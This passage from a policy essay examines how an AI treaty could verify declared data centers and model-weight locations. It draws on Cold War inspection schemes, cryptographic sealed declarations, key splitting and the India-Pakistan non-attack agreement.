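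The shelters also complicated arms control. A later chapter of the OTA report, *Arms Control Considerations and MX Basing Options*, explains that the Soviet Union regarded each shelter as a missile launcher, which would have added 4,600 launchers to the American total. American officials replied that a shelter could not fire a missile without separate launching equipment. The chapter also explains that if the Soviet Union built a similar system, it could hide extra missiles from inspectors in thousands of empty shelters, or keep the missiles in storage and move them into the shelters all at once.

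The United States never deployed the 200 missiles this way. The program shrank to 50 missiles in existing silos, which were as vulnerable as before (Zwart 2012). Zwart attributes this to arms control concerns, rivalry between the military services, competition for money, and above all the struggle between the Reagan administration and the missile's opponents in Congress. The outcome is therefore weak evidence about whether the concealment would have worked.

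The same method would not work for large data centers. A convincing decoy for a campus of 100,000 H100 chips would have to give off as much heat as the real one, which means using about 140 megawatts. Twenty-two decoys would together use about 3.1 gigawatts. A treaty could still limit a country's total number of chips without listing their locations, by counting them as they leave the factory, much as the Soviet Union would have counted missiles at the assembly area. But inspectors who did not know where the chips were could not check what they were computing.

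Decoys for model weights would be very easy to make. A well-encrypted file looks like random data to anyone without the key, so a developer could put an encrypted copy on one drive and random numbers on 22 others. But it would be impossible to verify the total number of copies. The MX checks worked because each missile had to come from a single place, carried by an enormous vehicle, whereas anyone with access to a set of weights can make another copy in the same room.

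Decoys are also less effective against a thief than against a missile attack. The MX shelters would have forced the Soviet Union to spend thousands of warheads at once, but a thief can try one building at a time. With one real copy among 23 buildings, the thief would need an average of 12 attempts, or 23 if the developer moved the copy to a random building after each attempt. The developer would also have to guard every building equally well, because extra guards at one building would reveal where the copy was. The developer might do better to spend the same money protecting the real copy.

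### Revealing one zone at a time

In the early 1960s the Soviet Union argued that inspection should increase only in proportion to disarmament. Louis Sohn, a Harvard law professor, proposed a way to do this. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Sohn Discusses Arms Control*, each country would divide its weapons equally among ten territories, and the other country would choose one territory for complete disarmament under full inspection. A government that kept extra weapons in one territory could not know whether its rival would choose that territory next.

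Western governments developed versions of this idea. The U.S. State Department's *Paper, November 21* proposed that every member of NATO and the Warsaw Pact divide itself into 12 zones and declare how many missiles and bombers of each type it had in each zone. At the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, the British delegate Joseph Godber explained that inspectors would enter 10 percent of the zones, chosen by the other side, when countries had eliminated 10 percent of their arms, and 20 percent when they had eliminated 20 percent.

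The Soviet Union showed little interest. In March 1962 US Secretary of State Dean Rusk offered detailed plans and proposed a special subcommittee. The Soviet delegation had not responded by 11 April, according to a British minister's parliamentary answer in Hansard (1962). A week later the United States presented a disarmament plan that included "progressive zonal inspection of selected areas", as The Press' *New Arms Plan* (1962) reported from Geneva.

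The method gives a rival totals for every zone at the start, but locations only for the zones it has chosen to inspect. If a government hides weapons in one of 12 zones, inspectors have about an 8 percent chance of choosing that zone first and a 50 percent chance of choosing it among their first six. If it hides weapons in three zones, the chances of choosing at least one of them rise to 25 percent and 91 percent. These figures assume the weapons stay where they are.

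The hardest part would have been keeping anything from being moved out of the zone chosen for inspection. The U.S. State Department's 1962 *Report of the Inspection Study Group* found that watching traffic would take far more inspectors than any other task. Covering the boundaries of every zone was impractical, so the group suggested sealing off only the chosen one. Traffic out of that zone would stop for a few hours, with aircraft watching, while the whole inspection force went to the boundary. The inspectors would then spread out to their regular posts. The group also warned that a government might draw its zone boundaries to make inspection harder.

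The study group thought American intelligence could probably check Soviet declarations of bombers and fixed launch sites without inspectors, but not declarations of mobile launchers or missile stockpiles. It therefore wanted fixed launch sites included in any agreement that limited missiles. Similarly, outsiders can check a declaration of data centers, which are large buildings, far more easily than a declaration of copies of model weights.

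Zonal inspection would be easier with data centers in one respect, because the buildings cannot be moved and a truck full of chips is hard to hide at a roadblock. But someone could send a set of model weights out of the zone over a network in less than an hour. To prevent that, inspectors would have to cut or monitor every connection the moment they announced which zone they had chosen, and someone could still carry the weights out on a drive in a bag.

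Sohn's plan also had a safeguard that an AI treaty would probably lack. Each country had to give up the weapons in the chosen territory, so a rival that learned their positions would find none left there to attack. An AI data center would usually keep working after inspectors had opened its zone, so its location would remain useful to a saboteur. After 12 rounds, the rival would have the whole list. Zones would therefore only delay disclosure, though the delay could help if the two sides came to trust each other or if the talks collapsed early. The method would be most useful for small groups of chips that satellites cannot find.

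### Sealing the whole list at the start

A state can also commit itself to a complete list while keeping the entries secret. Philippe, Glaser and Felten designed such a system for North Korea in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*. The United States wanted a full declaration of North Korea's nuclear sites, and North Korea feared handing over a list of targets that would remain useful if the talks failed. Glaser and Philippe had applied an earlier version of the idea to stocks of warheads in *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (2017).

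The system uses a hash function, which turns a record of any length into a short code, often 256 bits long. The same record always produces the same code, and changing one character produces a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody can practically reconstruct a random record from its code or find two records with the same code. The code is a cryptographic commitment, meaning that the owner can keep the record hidden and reveal it later but cannot alter it.

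For a list of AI sites, the procedure would work like this:

1. The state writes a record for each site, giving its location, its type and what it contains.
2. It adds a long random number of its own to each record. It also adds one supplied by the other side, which proves that the record is not older than that number.
3. It puts each record through the hash function and publishes the resulting code.
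4. When a site is due for inspection, the state reveals that record and its random numbers. The other side puts them through the same function and checks that the code matches.
5. Inspectors visit the site and compare it with the record.

The state's own random number prevents the other side from guessing the record. Suppose North Korea hashed only the location, type and status of each site. If locations were given to the nearest minute of latitude and longitude, the map would have 151,200 grid points. With ten types of site and three statuses, there would be about 4.5 million possible records. A computer that hashed a million a second could try them all in less than five seconds and see which codes matched. Adding a secret 256-bit random number multiplies the possibilities by about 10⁷⁷, which is far too many to try. The number supplied by the other side doesn't give this protection, because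 the other side already knows it.

Publishing a separate code for every site would still reveal how many sites there were. Philippe and his coauthors avoid this by combining the codes in a Merkle tree. With four sites, the state hashes the codes for sites 1 and 2 together, does the same for sites 3 and 4, and then hashes the two results to get a top code, the only one it publishes. To reveal site 4, it supplies that site's record, the code for site 3, and the combined code for sites 1 and 2. The other side can then recalculate the top code and confirm that site 4 was on the original list, without learning anything about the other three.

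In the full version for North Korea, the tree has a place for every grid point, including those with no site. The top code could fit on a slip of paper, and opening one location would take its record and 18 other codes. A country of 9 million square kilometers would have about 4 million grid points at the same resolution, and opening one location would take 22 other codes instead of 18. An ordinary computer could handle either tree.

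Part of a record can also stay sealed after the rest is opened. In the North Korean example, the state first reveals a storage site's type and location, and only later the number of warheads and the quantities of uranium and plutonium. A state could likewise reveal a data center's address and capacity first and keep the tenants' identities sealed until a dispute required disclosing them. For regular updates, the state would sign each new top code together with a code for the previous one, which would bind the state to the whole history of its declarations.

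Under START, neither side could take back what it had declared. Sealing solves this problem, because a state that had published only a top code could leave failed talks without having told its rival where any of its data centers were.

The secrecy depends on safe storage as well as on the mathematics. Somebody has to keep the original records and random numbers to open them later, and a spy who stole that file would have the entire list. If the state lost the file, it could not prove that it had told the truth. Companies could reduce the danger of theft by sealing the records of their own sites and giving the government only a code to add to the national tree, so that the records would be in several places instead of one.

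A hash function can also become insecure over time. Researchers found two documents with the same code under an older function, SHA-1, years after experts had begun to expect it. Such a failure might let a state substitute a false record for a true one. A different failure, much harder to bring about, would expose the records themselves. Philippe and colleagues suggest combining functions chosen by both sides, so that the commitment stays secure if at least one of the functions does. States could also renew their commitments with newer functions, although this would not withdraw codes they had already published.

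### Opening a sample

Opening every record would defeat the purpose of sealing them, so inspectors would check a sample. Suppose a state seals 40 records, 4 of them are false, and inspectors open 4 at random. They miss all the false ones only if every record they open is among the 36 true ones. The chance of this is

(36/40) × (35/39) × (34/38) × (33/37) ≈ 0.64

They therefore have about a 36 percent chance of finding at least one false record, assuming that they recognize it when they visit.

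| Records opened, out of 40 | Chance of a find if 4 are false | Chance of a find if 1 is false |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 36% | 10% |
| 8 | 61% | 20% |
| 10 | 70% | 25% |
| 20 | 95% | 50% |

Inspectors would have to learn the locations of half the sites to have a 95 percent chance of detecting cheating. Detection and the exposure of sites rise together, as in Coe and Vaynman's model, but here the parties can choose how quickly. They might open four records a year and increase the number as relations improved. A 36 percent chance of being caught could deter a state that had much to lose, but it would not reassure a rival that feared a single secret project, since a sample of four would miss one false record nine times out of ten.

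These figures depend on a random choice. Philippe and his coauthors expect that North Korea would rather choose the order itself, beginning with sites that the United States already knew about. This would protect it longer, but a cheating government could leave its false records until last. The *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025) from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, suggests making such choices with public random number generators. In its example, a state without a treaty partner limits its deployed missiles and periodically proves that some of its silos are empty. The random numbers determine which silos it has to show, and satellites photograph them.

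Sampling exposes fixed sites permanently, because a data center's address stays known once inspectors have opened its record. If they opened four records a year, they would know all 40 addresses after ten years. A developer could, however, move its weights after an inspection, delete the old copy, and seal a new record, so the inspectors would know only where the weights used to be.

### What a sealed list cannot prove

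Sealing a list lets inspectors confirm that the state has not changed it since, but not that the list is complete. If a state has 45 sites and seals true records for only 40, inspectors could open all 40 records without finding anything wrong.

More advanced cryptography does not remove this limit. Perry and Zhukov (2025), in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, add zero-knowledge proofs, which let a state prove that its warheads comply with a treaty without revealing the details. A government might similarly prove that the chip counts in its 40 sealed records total less than a cap. The proof would cover only the numbers in those records, so it would not account for chips in an unlisted building.

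Sealing makes an omission easier to prove once somebody finds the missing site. In the North Korean scheme, the United States could give the coordinates of a suspected site, and North Korea would reveal that part of its sealed declaration to show whether it had listed a site there. If it had, the two sides would schedule an inspection for later; if not, inspectors would make a special visit to check for banned activity. North Korea could not add the site after the accusation, so it would have a reason to list everything from the start.

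A rival could abuse these challenges, because each answer confirms or rules out a location. If it could ask about every office a developer rented, it would soon know which ones were on the list. A treaty would need to cap the number of challenges or require some evidence for each, and either rule would also hinder honest investigators.

Finding the site takes other methods. Baker and colleagues treat finding hidden data centers and checking declared ones as separate tasks, and suggest that whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence could help with both. A whistleblower might be the only realistic way to learn about an extra copy of the weights. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs fairly simple to set up but are uncertain how well they would work, since much depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

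### Which sites to declare openly and which to seal

The methods suit the two kinds of site very differently.

| Method | What a rival learns at the start | What it costs verification | Data centers | Weight-storage sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted circulation | Everything | Nothing | Suitable | Suitable, but the rival still gets the address |
| Rounded coordinates | The neighborhood | Little, if inspectors get the address before a visit | No use for large sites | Some use in a city |
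| Totals with hidden positions | The number of items | Inspectors cannot check individual sites | Possible for chip totals, but not for how the chips are used | Cheap, but nobody can verify the total |
| One zone at a time | Totals for each zone | Unopened zones go unchecked | Most useful for small sites | Poor, because copies can leave over a network |
| Sealed records | Only that a list exists | Unopened records go unchecked | Unnecessary for large sites, useful for small ones | Useful, but extra copies may go undetected |

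The comparison supports declaring the locations of large data centers to the other parties in unsealed form, with restricted circulation, while sealing the locations of model weights. A rival probably already knows the address of a large campus, so sealing it would protect almost nothing. It would also prevent inspectors from visiting the site or installing cameras or meters there until the state opened the record. Sealing the location of a backup copy of the weights would protect information that a rival might never discover on its own.

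But size would be a better dividing line than the type of site. A treaty with a low threshold for declaring sites would also cover small server rooms that are as hard to find as a backup drive, and these could go in the sealed part. A state might exaggerate how hard its sites were to find, so the treaty would need a fixed cutoff, such as a power demand of 14 megawatts, roughly what 10,000 H100s require. Sites above the cutoff would go on the open list, and the rest would stay sealed until inspectors chose them.

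Sealing would also only partly hide where model weights are kept. A data center that runs a model must hold a copy of its weights, so a rival that knows where a developer rents computing power can narrow its search to those sites. If the developer's best model runs at 3 of 12 declared campuses, a thief who picks a campus at random has a 25 percent chance of choosing one that holds a copy. A sealed record protects backups well, but it protects working copies only while the tenants' identities are also secret.

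A treaty that only limits training does not need even a sealed list of where model weights are kept, and omitting the list means it cannot be stolen. If the treaty restricts how a model is used, a sealed list would let inspectors test accusations. For example, if a former employee reported a copy in a particular office, the state would have to show whether that office was on the list. The state could not claim afterwards to have declared an office that was missing from it.

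## Protecting sites and weights after they are declared

A sealed list can hide a backup copy of the weights or a small server room, but a rival will know where the largest campuses are. Hardened construction and large numbers protected missiles in silos, while movement protected missiles on trucks. The owner of a data center cannot move the building, but it can make the site harder to disable and avoid depending on any one site.

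### Defending the building

The United Arab Emirates is reconsidering its plan for a 5-gigawatt AI campus after Iran's strikes on the Gulf. Officials are considering drone and missile interceptors, electronic jamming, blast-resistant concrete, and extra backup power and cooling, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. They may put some buildings underground and the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. Reuters could not find out how much these changes would add to the cost. G42, which is leading the project, said that work was progressing as planned.

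Secrecy had already failed to protect the campus. In April 2026, before the location was public, Iran's armed forces released a video with a map that they said showed the site of the first phase, a $30 billion cluster called Stargate UAE. Two people familiar with the project confirmed to Reuters that the site was near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops.

Air defense can lead an attacker to send more weapons, as hardening silos did. Suppose an attacker sends 20 drones and the defenses have a 90 percent chance of stopping each one. On average two get through, and the chance of stopping all 20 is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. If the defenses stop 99 percent of drones, that chance rises to 82 percent, but it falls to 67 percent if the attacker sends 40. A single drone that gets through may shut down a data center by hitting its power supply, whereas a missile force can lose some silos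 and still deter an attack.

Building underground offers more protection but costs more. Larry Hall, who sells bunkers in Kansas, puts the price of a new underground data center in the United States at more than $2,000 per square foot, about twice the price of one above ground (quoted in Jones, 2026, *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war*). A shelter for an average data center might cost $200 million before power, cooling and servers.

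This is a modest sum compared with the price of the chips. At $31,000 each, 100,000 H100s cost $3.1 billion. If they needed five of Hall's shelters, building underground would add about $500 million, or 16 percent of the chips' price. The delay may deter companies more. Hall estimates that an underground site takes more than three years to build, compared with one and a half to three years above ground, and few companies have chosen to build one.

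A bunker would probably stop the kind of drone that hit Amazon's buildings, but it might not stop an attack by a major power. The United States bombed Iran's Fordow enrichment plant even though it was built inside a mountain. A silo also only has to protect its missile until launch, whereas a training run needs outside power and cooling for weeks.

Storing spare transformers and cooling units away from the site may therefore be better value. In the Emirates, Amazon's servers seem to have suffered less damage than its buildings and supporting systems. Spare parts would have shortened some of the repairs, but only once the drone attacks had stopped.

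Ordinary security still matters against attackers who have no missiles. John Bekisz, a security consultant whom Jones interviewed, says operators use vehicle barriers, reinforced doors and blast-proof windows because they have long worried about car bombs and smuggled explosives. These measures suit threats like Seth Pendley's plot in Virginia but do little against a saboteur who works in the building.

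### Spreading the chips without hiding them

Spreading chips over several sites, as the Emirates will probably do, limits the loss from any one attack but leaves more sites to defend. A state with ten air-defense batteries can put all of them around a single campus, but only one at each of ten sites.

Spare chips would help a state recover from an attack, but they would make inspections harder. A state with 100,000 H100s could keep another 10,000 in reserve for about $310 million. The reserve could complete the smallest training run that the draft AI treaty bans (about 280,000 chip-hours) in 28 hours. Inspectors would have to confirm that the reserve stayed switched off until the state announced that it needed the chips.

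Some proposals would concentrate chips in fewer places, which would help inspectors. According to the notes to the draft treaty, on the If Anyone Builds It website, concentration would also make the chips easier to destroy if a country persisted in violating the treaty. A state that put its data centers in bunkers would weaken that threat, and its rivals might suspect that it was preparing to cheat.

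A country can disperse its chips and still be monitored as long as each site is large. A country with 1 million H100s could split them among ten campuses of 100,000, each visible from space. A treaty could set a minimum size for sites and limit the share of a country's chips that any one site may hold. The draft already allows large data centers to stay where they are, so it would mainly have to stop governments from merging them.

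Better chips might eventually make concentration unnecessary. The If Anyone Builds It notes cite an estimate of two to five years to develop chips that outsiders could monitor remotely and that a capable state could not secretly tamper with. Retrofitting existing chips might take another one or two years. According to the notes, there has been no significant progress toward this, and until there is, the only feasible alternative to concentration is destroying the chips.

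Scher and Thiergart describe one candidate, a secure processor attached to each AI chip inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if it detects tampering. They think engineers could design and test a version in less than two years. But a saboteur who learned how to trigger these enclosures could destroy thousands of chips without a bomb.

### Encrypting the weights and splitting the key

Model weights are easier to protect than buildings in one respect, because the owner can encrypt a stored copy so that a thief cannot read it without the key. The key is a secret number, often 256 bits (32 bytes) long, so a developer with a 4-terabyte model can concentrate on protecting those 32 bytes, as long as it keeps the key away from the drive.

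If the owner keeps the key in only one place, however, an attacker who destroys that place makes every encrypted copy of the model unusable. A second copy of the key would reduce this danger but give thieves another target. In 1979, the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method that avoids this problem by dividing a key into shares, so that a chosen number of them can rebuild it but any smaller number reveals nothing about it.

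The simplest version uses a straight line. Suppose the key is 7. The owner picks a random slope, say 5, and draws the line *y* = 7 + 5*x*. One site receives the point (1, 12), another receives (2, 17), and a third receives (3, 22). Any two points determine the line, which crosses the vertical axis at 7. A thief with only the point (1, 12) learns nothing useful, because a line through that point can cross the axis anywhere. Real systems use much larger numbers and a form of arithmetic that prevents a single point from narrowing the possibilities.

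The table assumes that each site has a 1 percent chance per year of losing its share or key to a thief and a 10 percent chance of being destroyed, and that all these events are independent.

| Where the owner keeps the key | Chance that a thief gets it | Chance that the owner loses it |
|---|---|---|
| Whole key at one site | 1% | 10% |
| Whole key at each of two sites | 2% | 1% |
| Three shares, any two rebuild it | 0.03% | 2.8% |
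| Five shares, any two rebuild it | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| Five shares, any three rebuild it | 0.001% | 0.9% |

Splitting a key into five shares, any two of which can rebuild it, protects better against both theft and sabotage than keeping two whole copies. A thief would also need the encrypted file. This is the closest weights come to a missile force's advantage, which is that an attacker has to succeed at several places before gaining anything.

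The figures would be much worse if the sites shared a weakness. A single administrator with access to all five shares could steal the key, and a single flaw in the software that guards the shares could expose them all. The owner would do better to give each share to different staff, who protect it with a different system.

Encryption protects model weights much less while they are in use, because chips normally have to decrypt them to run the model. Some Nvidia chips can keep data and code in a protected area called a trusted execution environment. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not be secure enough to keep out a well-resourced state.

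The slow connections that Scher and Thiergart propose as a limit on training would also hinder thieves, because copying the weights could take weeks, giving the owner time to notice. Slow connections would not stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a drive.

### How many copies to keep

Murat Kantarcioglu, a computer scientist at Virginia Tech, told Jones that the cheapest way to protect data from attack is to store copies in different regions. This is good advice for a bank's records, but each usable copy of a model's weights gives a thief another chance to steal them.

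Suppose every usable copy has a 1 percent chance of being stolen each year, independently of the others. With *n* copies, the chance that a thief gets at least one is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

If each copy of the weights has an independent 1 percent chance of being stolen, the chance that at least one is stolen is about 2 percent for two copies and 18 percent for twenty. If each copy also has an independent 10 percent chance of being destroyed, the chance of losing all n copies is 0.1ⁿ.

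| Usable copies | Chance of at least one theft | Chance of losing every copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 2 | 2% | 1% |
| 3 | 3% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 5% | 0.001% |
| 20 | 18% | Almost zero |

The second and third copies provide almost all the protection against sabotage, but every added copy raises the risk of theft. If theft and total loss would be equally bad for the owner, two copies are best and three are nearly as good. If theft would be ten times worse than loss, one copy is slightly better than two. If loss would be ten times worse than theft, three copies are best. The best number therefore stays between one and three even when the owner's priorities change a great deal.

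An owner who only needed the weights to survive could keep two or three working copies and any number of encrypted backups, with the decryption key split into shares. Companies keep more usable copies than that mainly to serve customers.

The distance between copies matters as well as their number. If all the copies are in one region, and a military campaign has a 5 percent chance of destroying everything there, the risk of losing them all is at least 5 percent, however many there are. With theft, if a single flaw exposed either all twenty copies or none, the chance of a theft would stay near 1 percent instead of rising to 18 percent. But an owner with twenty copies would probably guard each one less carefully, which would raise the chance of theft per copy.

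### The India-Pakistan agreement

States can also try to protect declared sites by promising not to attack them. India and Pakistan have had such an agreement on nuclear sites for more than three decades. Israel's attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 made Pakistan fear for its own plants, and both governments worried about air strikes for the next few years. In December 1985 their leaders publicly promised not to attack these sites, according to Mehmood's *Assessing the Efficacy of the India-Pakistan Agreement on Prohibition of Attack* (2024). Rajiv Gandhi and Benazir Bhutto signed the written version on 31 December 1988.

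The *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement* (Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 1988) has only three articles, the last of which covers ratification. Each country promises to refrain from "any action aimed at causing the destruction of, or damage to" the other's nuclear installations. Every 1 January, each gives the other the latitude and longitude of its sites, and must report any change.

India and Pakistan do not publish the lists of nuclear installations they exchange each year. They made the first exchange on 1 January 1992 and the 35th in a row on 1 January 2026, ETV Bharat reported, even though relations were very cold after four days of fighting the previous May.

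An air force could use the coordinates to plan an attack, but under the promise not to attack, it can also use them to avoid the sites. Mehmood presumes that both militaries mark the sites in their weapons and plans as places they must not hit, which would also help prevent accidents. Commanders who still wanted to attack one would need permission from their political leaders, and the delay would give diplomats more time. He adds that the agreement has let both countries spend less on defending the sites.

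Mehmood cites critics who think the exchange is largely symbolic, because nuclear deterrence prevents attacks and satellites can find the sites. Another critic, the political scientist Julian Spencer-Churchill, argues that the lists could help an aggressor carry out a surprise attack. These objections partly conflict, since a list of sites that satellites have already found cannot help an attacker much. Mehmood concludes that the agreement makes neither side dangerously vulnerable.

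The agreement has no inspections and no penalties. During the negotiations, Pakistan wanted a clause on regular contacts to help carry out the agreement, but India feared that Pakistan would use it to introduce inspections, and Pakistan dropped the clause. Akhtar and Neog point out in *Through the Sands of Time* (2024) that outsiders cannot tell whether the lists include every site the definition covers. Neither government can be sure that the other's list is complete.

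The fighting in May 2025 was a harder test than the annual exchange, but the result is unclear. Pakistan Telegraph's *With approx 190 warheads, India widens nuke arsenal lead over Pakistan* (2026) quotes the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute as saying that India struck Pakistani air and missile bases "likely to have nuclear-related roles". The agreement covers any installation with nuclear material "in any form", which might include a base that stored warheads. Whether India broke its promise would depend on what was at those bases, and Pakistan may not have listed them. The institute also found that both sides took steps to avoid escalation.

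### A no-attack pledge for AI

The United States and China could make a similar promise about declared AI data centers. It could reduce the danger from a mistake or from a commander acting alone, although it would not make an attack physically harder the way a silo did. An attack would also do more political damage to the attacker, who would be breaking a promise that covered that specific building.

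The pledge could encourage governments to list all their data centers. The India-Pakistan text protects "any" nuclear site in the other country, whether or not it is on the list. An AI pledge could instead cover only declared sites, so a government that hid a data center would leave it unprotected by the pledge. Governments might respond by listing too much, for example by calling a command bunker a data center. Unlike India and Pakistan, the parties would therefore need inspections to verify the lists.

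India and Pakistan are neighbors, and bombing a reactor could spread radioactive material over a wide area, so each has a reason not to attack the other's nuclear sites. The If Anyone Builds It notes assume that members could probably shut down a treaty violator's data center without much harm to the people around it, which would give an attacker less reason for restraint. Data centers may also be more like civilian and economic targets than like reactors. India has repeatedly proposed extending its agreement with Pakistan to such targets, and Pakistan has refused each time, according to NTI's *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement*.

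The pledge would also have to cover covert attacks. Mehmood recommends a separate India-Pakistan ban on cyberattacks against nuclear sites. In May 2025, the two countries combined cyber operations with military fighting for the first time. Even a ban on damaging AI data centers by any means would not cover theft, because copying the weights damages nothing. The parties could also promise not to steal weights, but they might never learn that someone had broken that promise.

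A pledge between two rivals, such as the United States and China, would not stop other attackers. It would not bind Iran, for example, which would also have no right to see the two countries' lists of declared sites.

The draft AI treaty lets members attack a state that they believe is violating its terms. If the no-attack pledge lapsed whenever one member accused another, it would offer little protection in a crisis, when it would be needed most. The parties could require the Executive Council to confirm a violation before the pledge lapses. That would make false accusations less dangerous, but a violator with allies on the Council might gain enough time to finish its training run.

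### Military use and the law of armed conflict

The law of armed conflict already protects civilian data centers to some extent. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) allows attacks only on objects that contribute effectively to military action and whose destruction brings a definite military advantage. It also prohibits attacks if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with that advantage. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it accepts a similar definition of a military target.

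A data center that serves only banks and hospitals would normally be a civilian object. One that helps an army choose targets could lose its protection from attack, even if most of its customers were civilians. Iran made this kind of argument when it said that Amazon's site in Bahrain had hosted work for the US military.

The protocol gives special protection to dams, dikes and nuclear power plants, but not to data centers. Akhtar and Neog note that even nuclear plants lose this protection under certain conditions. Mehmood warns that a state at war may exaggerate a plant's military value to justify attacking it. Exaggerating would be easier with a data center, because outsiders cannot see what its chips are doing.

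The draft treaty asks states to keep AI chips apart from most other chips, since a mixture could make inspections harder. Separation would also make an attack on an AI site less likely to cut off banks and payment firms, as the strikes in the Gulf did. But an attacker could justify a strike more easily if it put fewer civilians at risk.

There are three ways to handle military use in a pledge, and each has a cost:

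- The parties could protect every declared data center, as India and Pakistan do for civilian and military nuclear sites. But a government is unlikely to spare computers that are directing attacks on its troops.
- They could protect only sites with no military work. Inspectors would then need to know who used each site, which is some of the most useful information for a saboteur.
- They could limit the promise to peacetime. It would then cover preventive strikes and secret sabotage, and leave wartime attacks to the existing law.

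A peacetime pledge seems the most realistic of these. It would address the fear that a rival might attack to avoid being overtaken, and it would not require inspectors to distinguish civilian from military computing. It would not have protected Amazon's sites in the Gulf, which Iran struck during a war. States could reduce the danger of wartime strikes by keeping large campuses away from military bases, which the Emirates did not do with Stargate UAE.

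### Suspending declarations in a crisis

START I let a country scatter its forces and stop most of its reporting in an emergency. An AI treaty could include a similar clause, so that a government expecting an attack could stop telling its rival where it was sending chips and weights. This would give weights some protection, because the rival's list would be out of date as soon as the developer moved them.

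A government could use the suspension to train a banned model. A site with 100,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations, the draft treaty's limit, in less than three hours. Under START I, inspections resumed four days after a dispersal ended. If an AI treaty copied that rule and a crisis lasted one day, the site would have five days without inspection, or 12 million chip-hours. That is enough for about 43 runs at the limit, or one run 43 times as large.

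A government could hardly build many missiles in five days, and inspectors could count the force when it returned to base. After a secret training run, however, the chips would look the same as before, and the new model could be on a drive in an office. START I also allowed the other country to suspend its own reporting. If a data center treaty copied this rule, each government might start training out of fear that the other already had.

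A safer clause in an AI treaty would let a government withhold the new locations of its weights and any chips it moved, while meters at the declared sites kept recording how much work the chips there did. The meters could store their records under seal for inspectors to read after the crisis, so that the rival learned nothing during it. START I had separate notices for the start of a dispersal and for the suspension of reporting and inspections, according to the US State Department's list.

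If a meter went missing, the government might say that an attack had destroyed it, and inspectors could not always disprove this. Inspectors would also discover a banned run only after the model existed. The other way to rule out such a run is to switch the chips off for as long as the suspension lasts. Satellites could partly check this by looking for the heat of a large site, but a government that relied on those chips for its defense would be unlikely to agree to switch them off.
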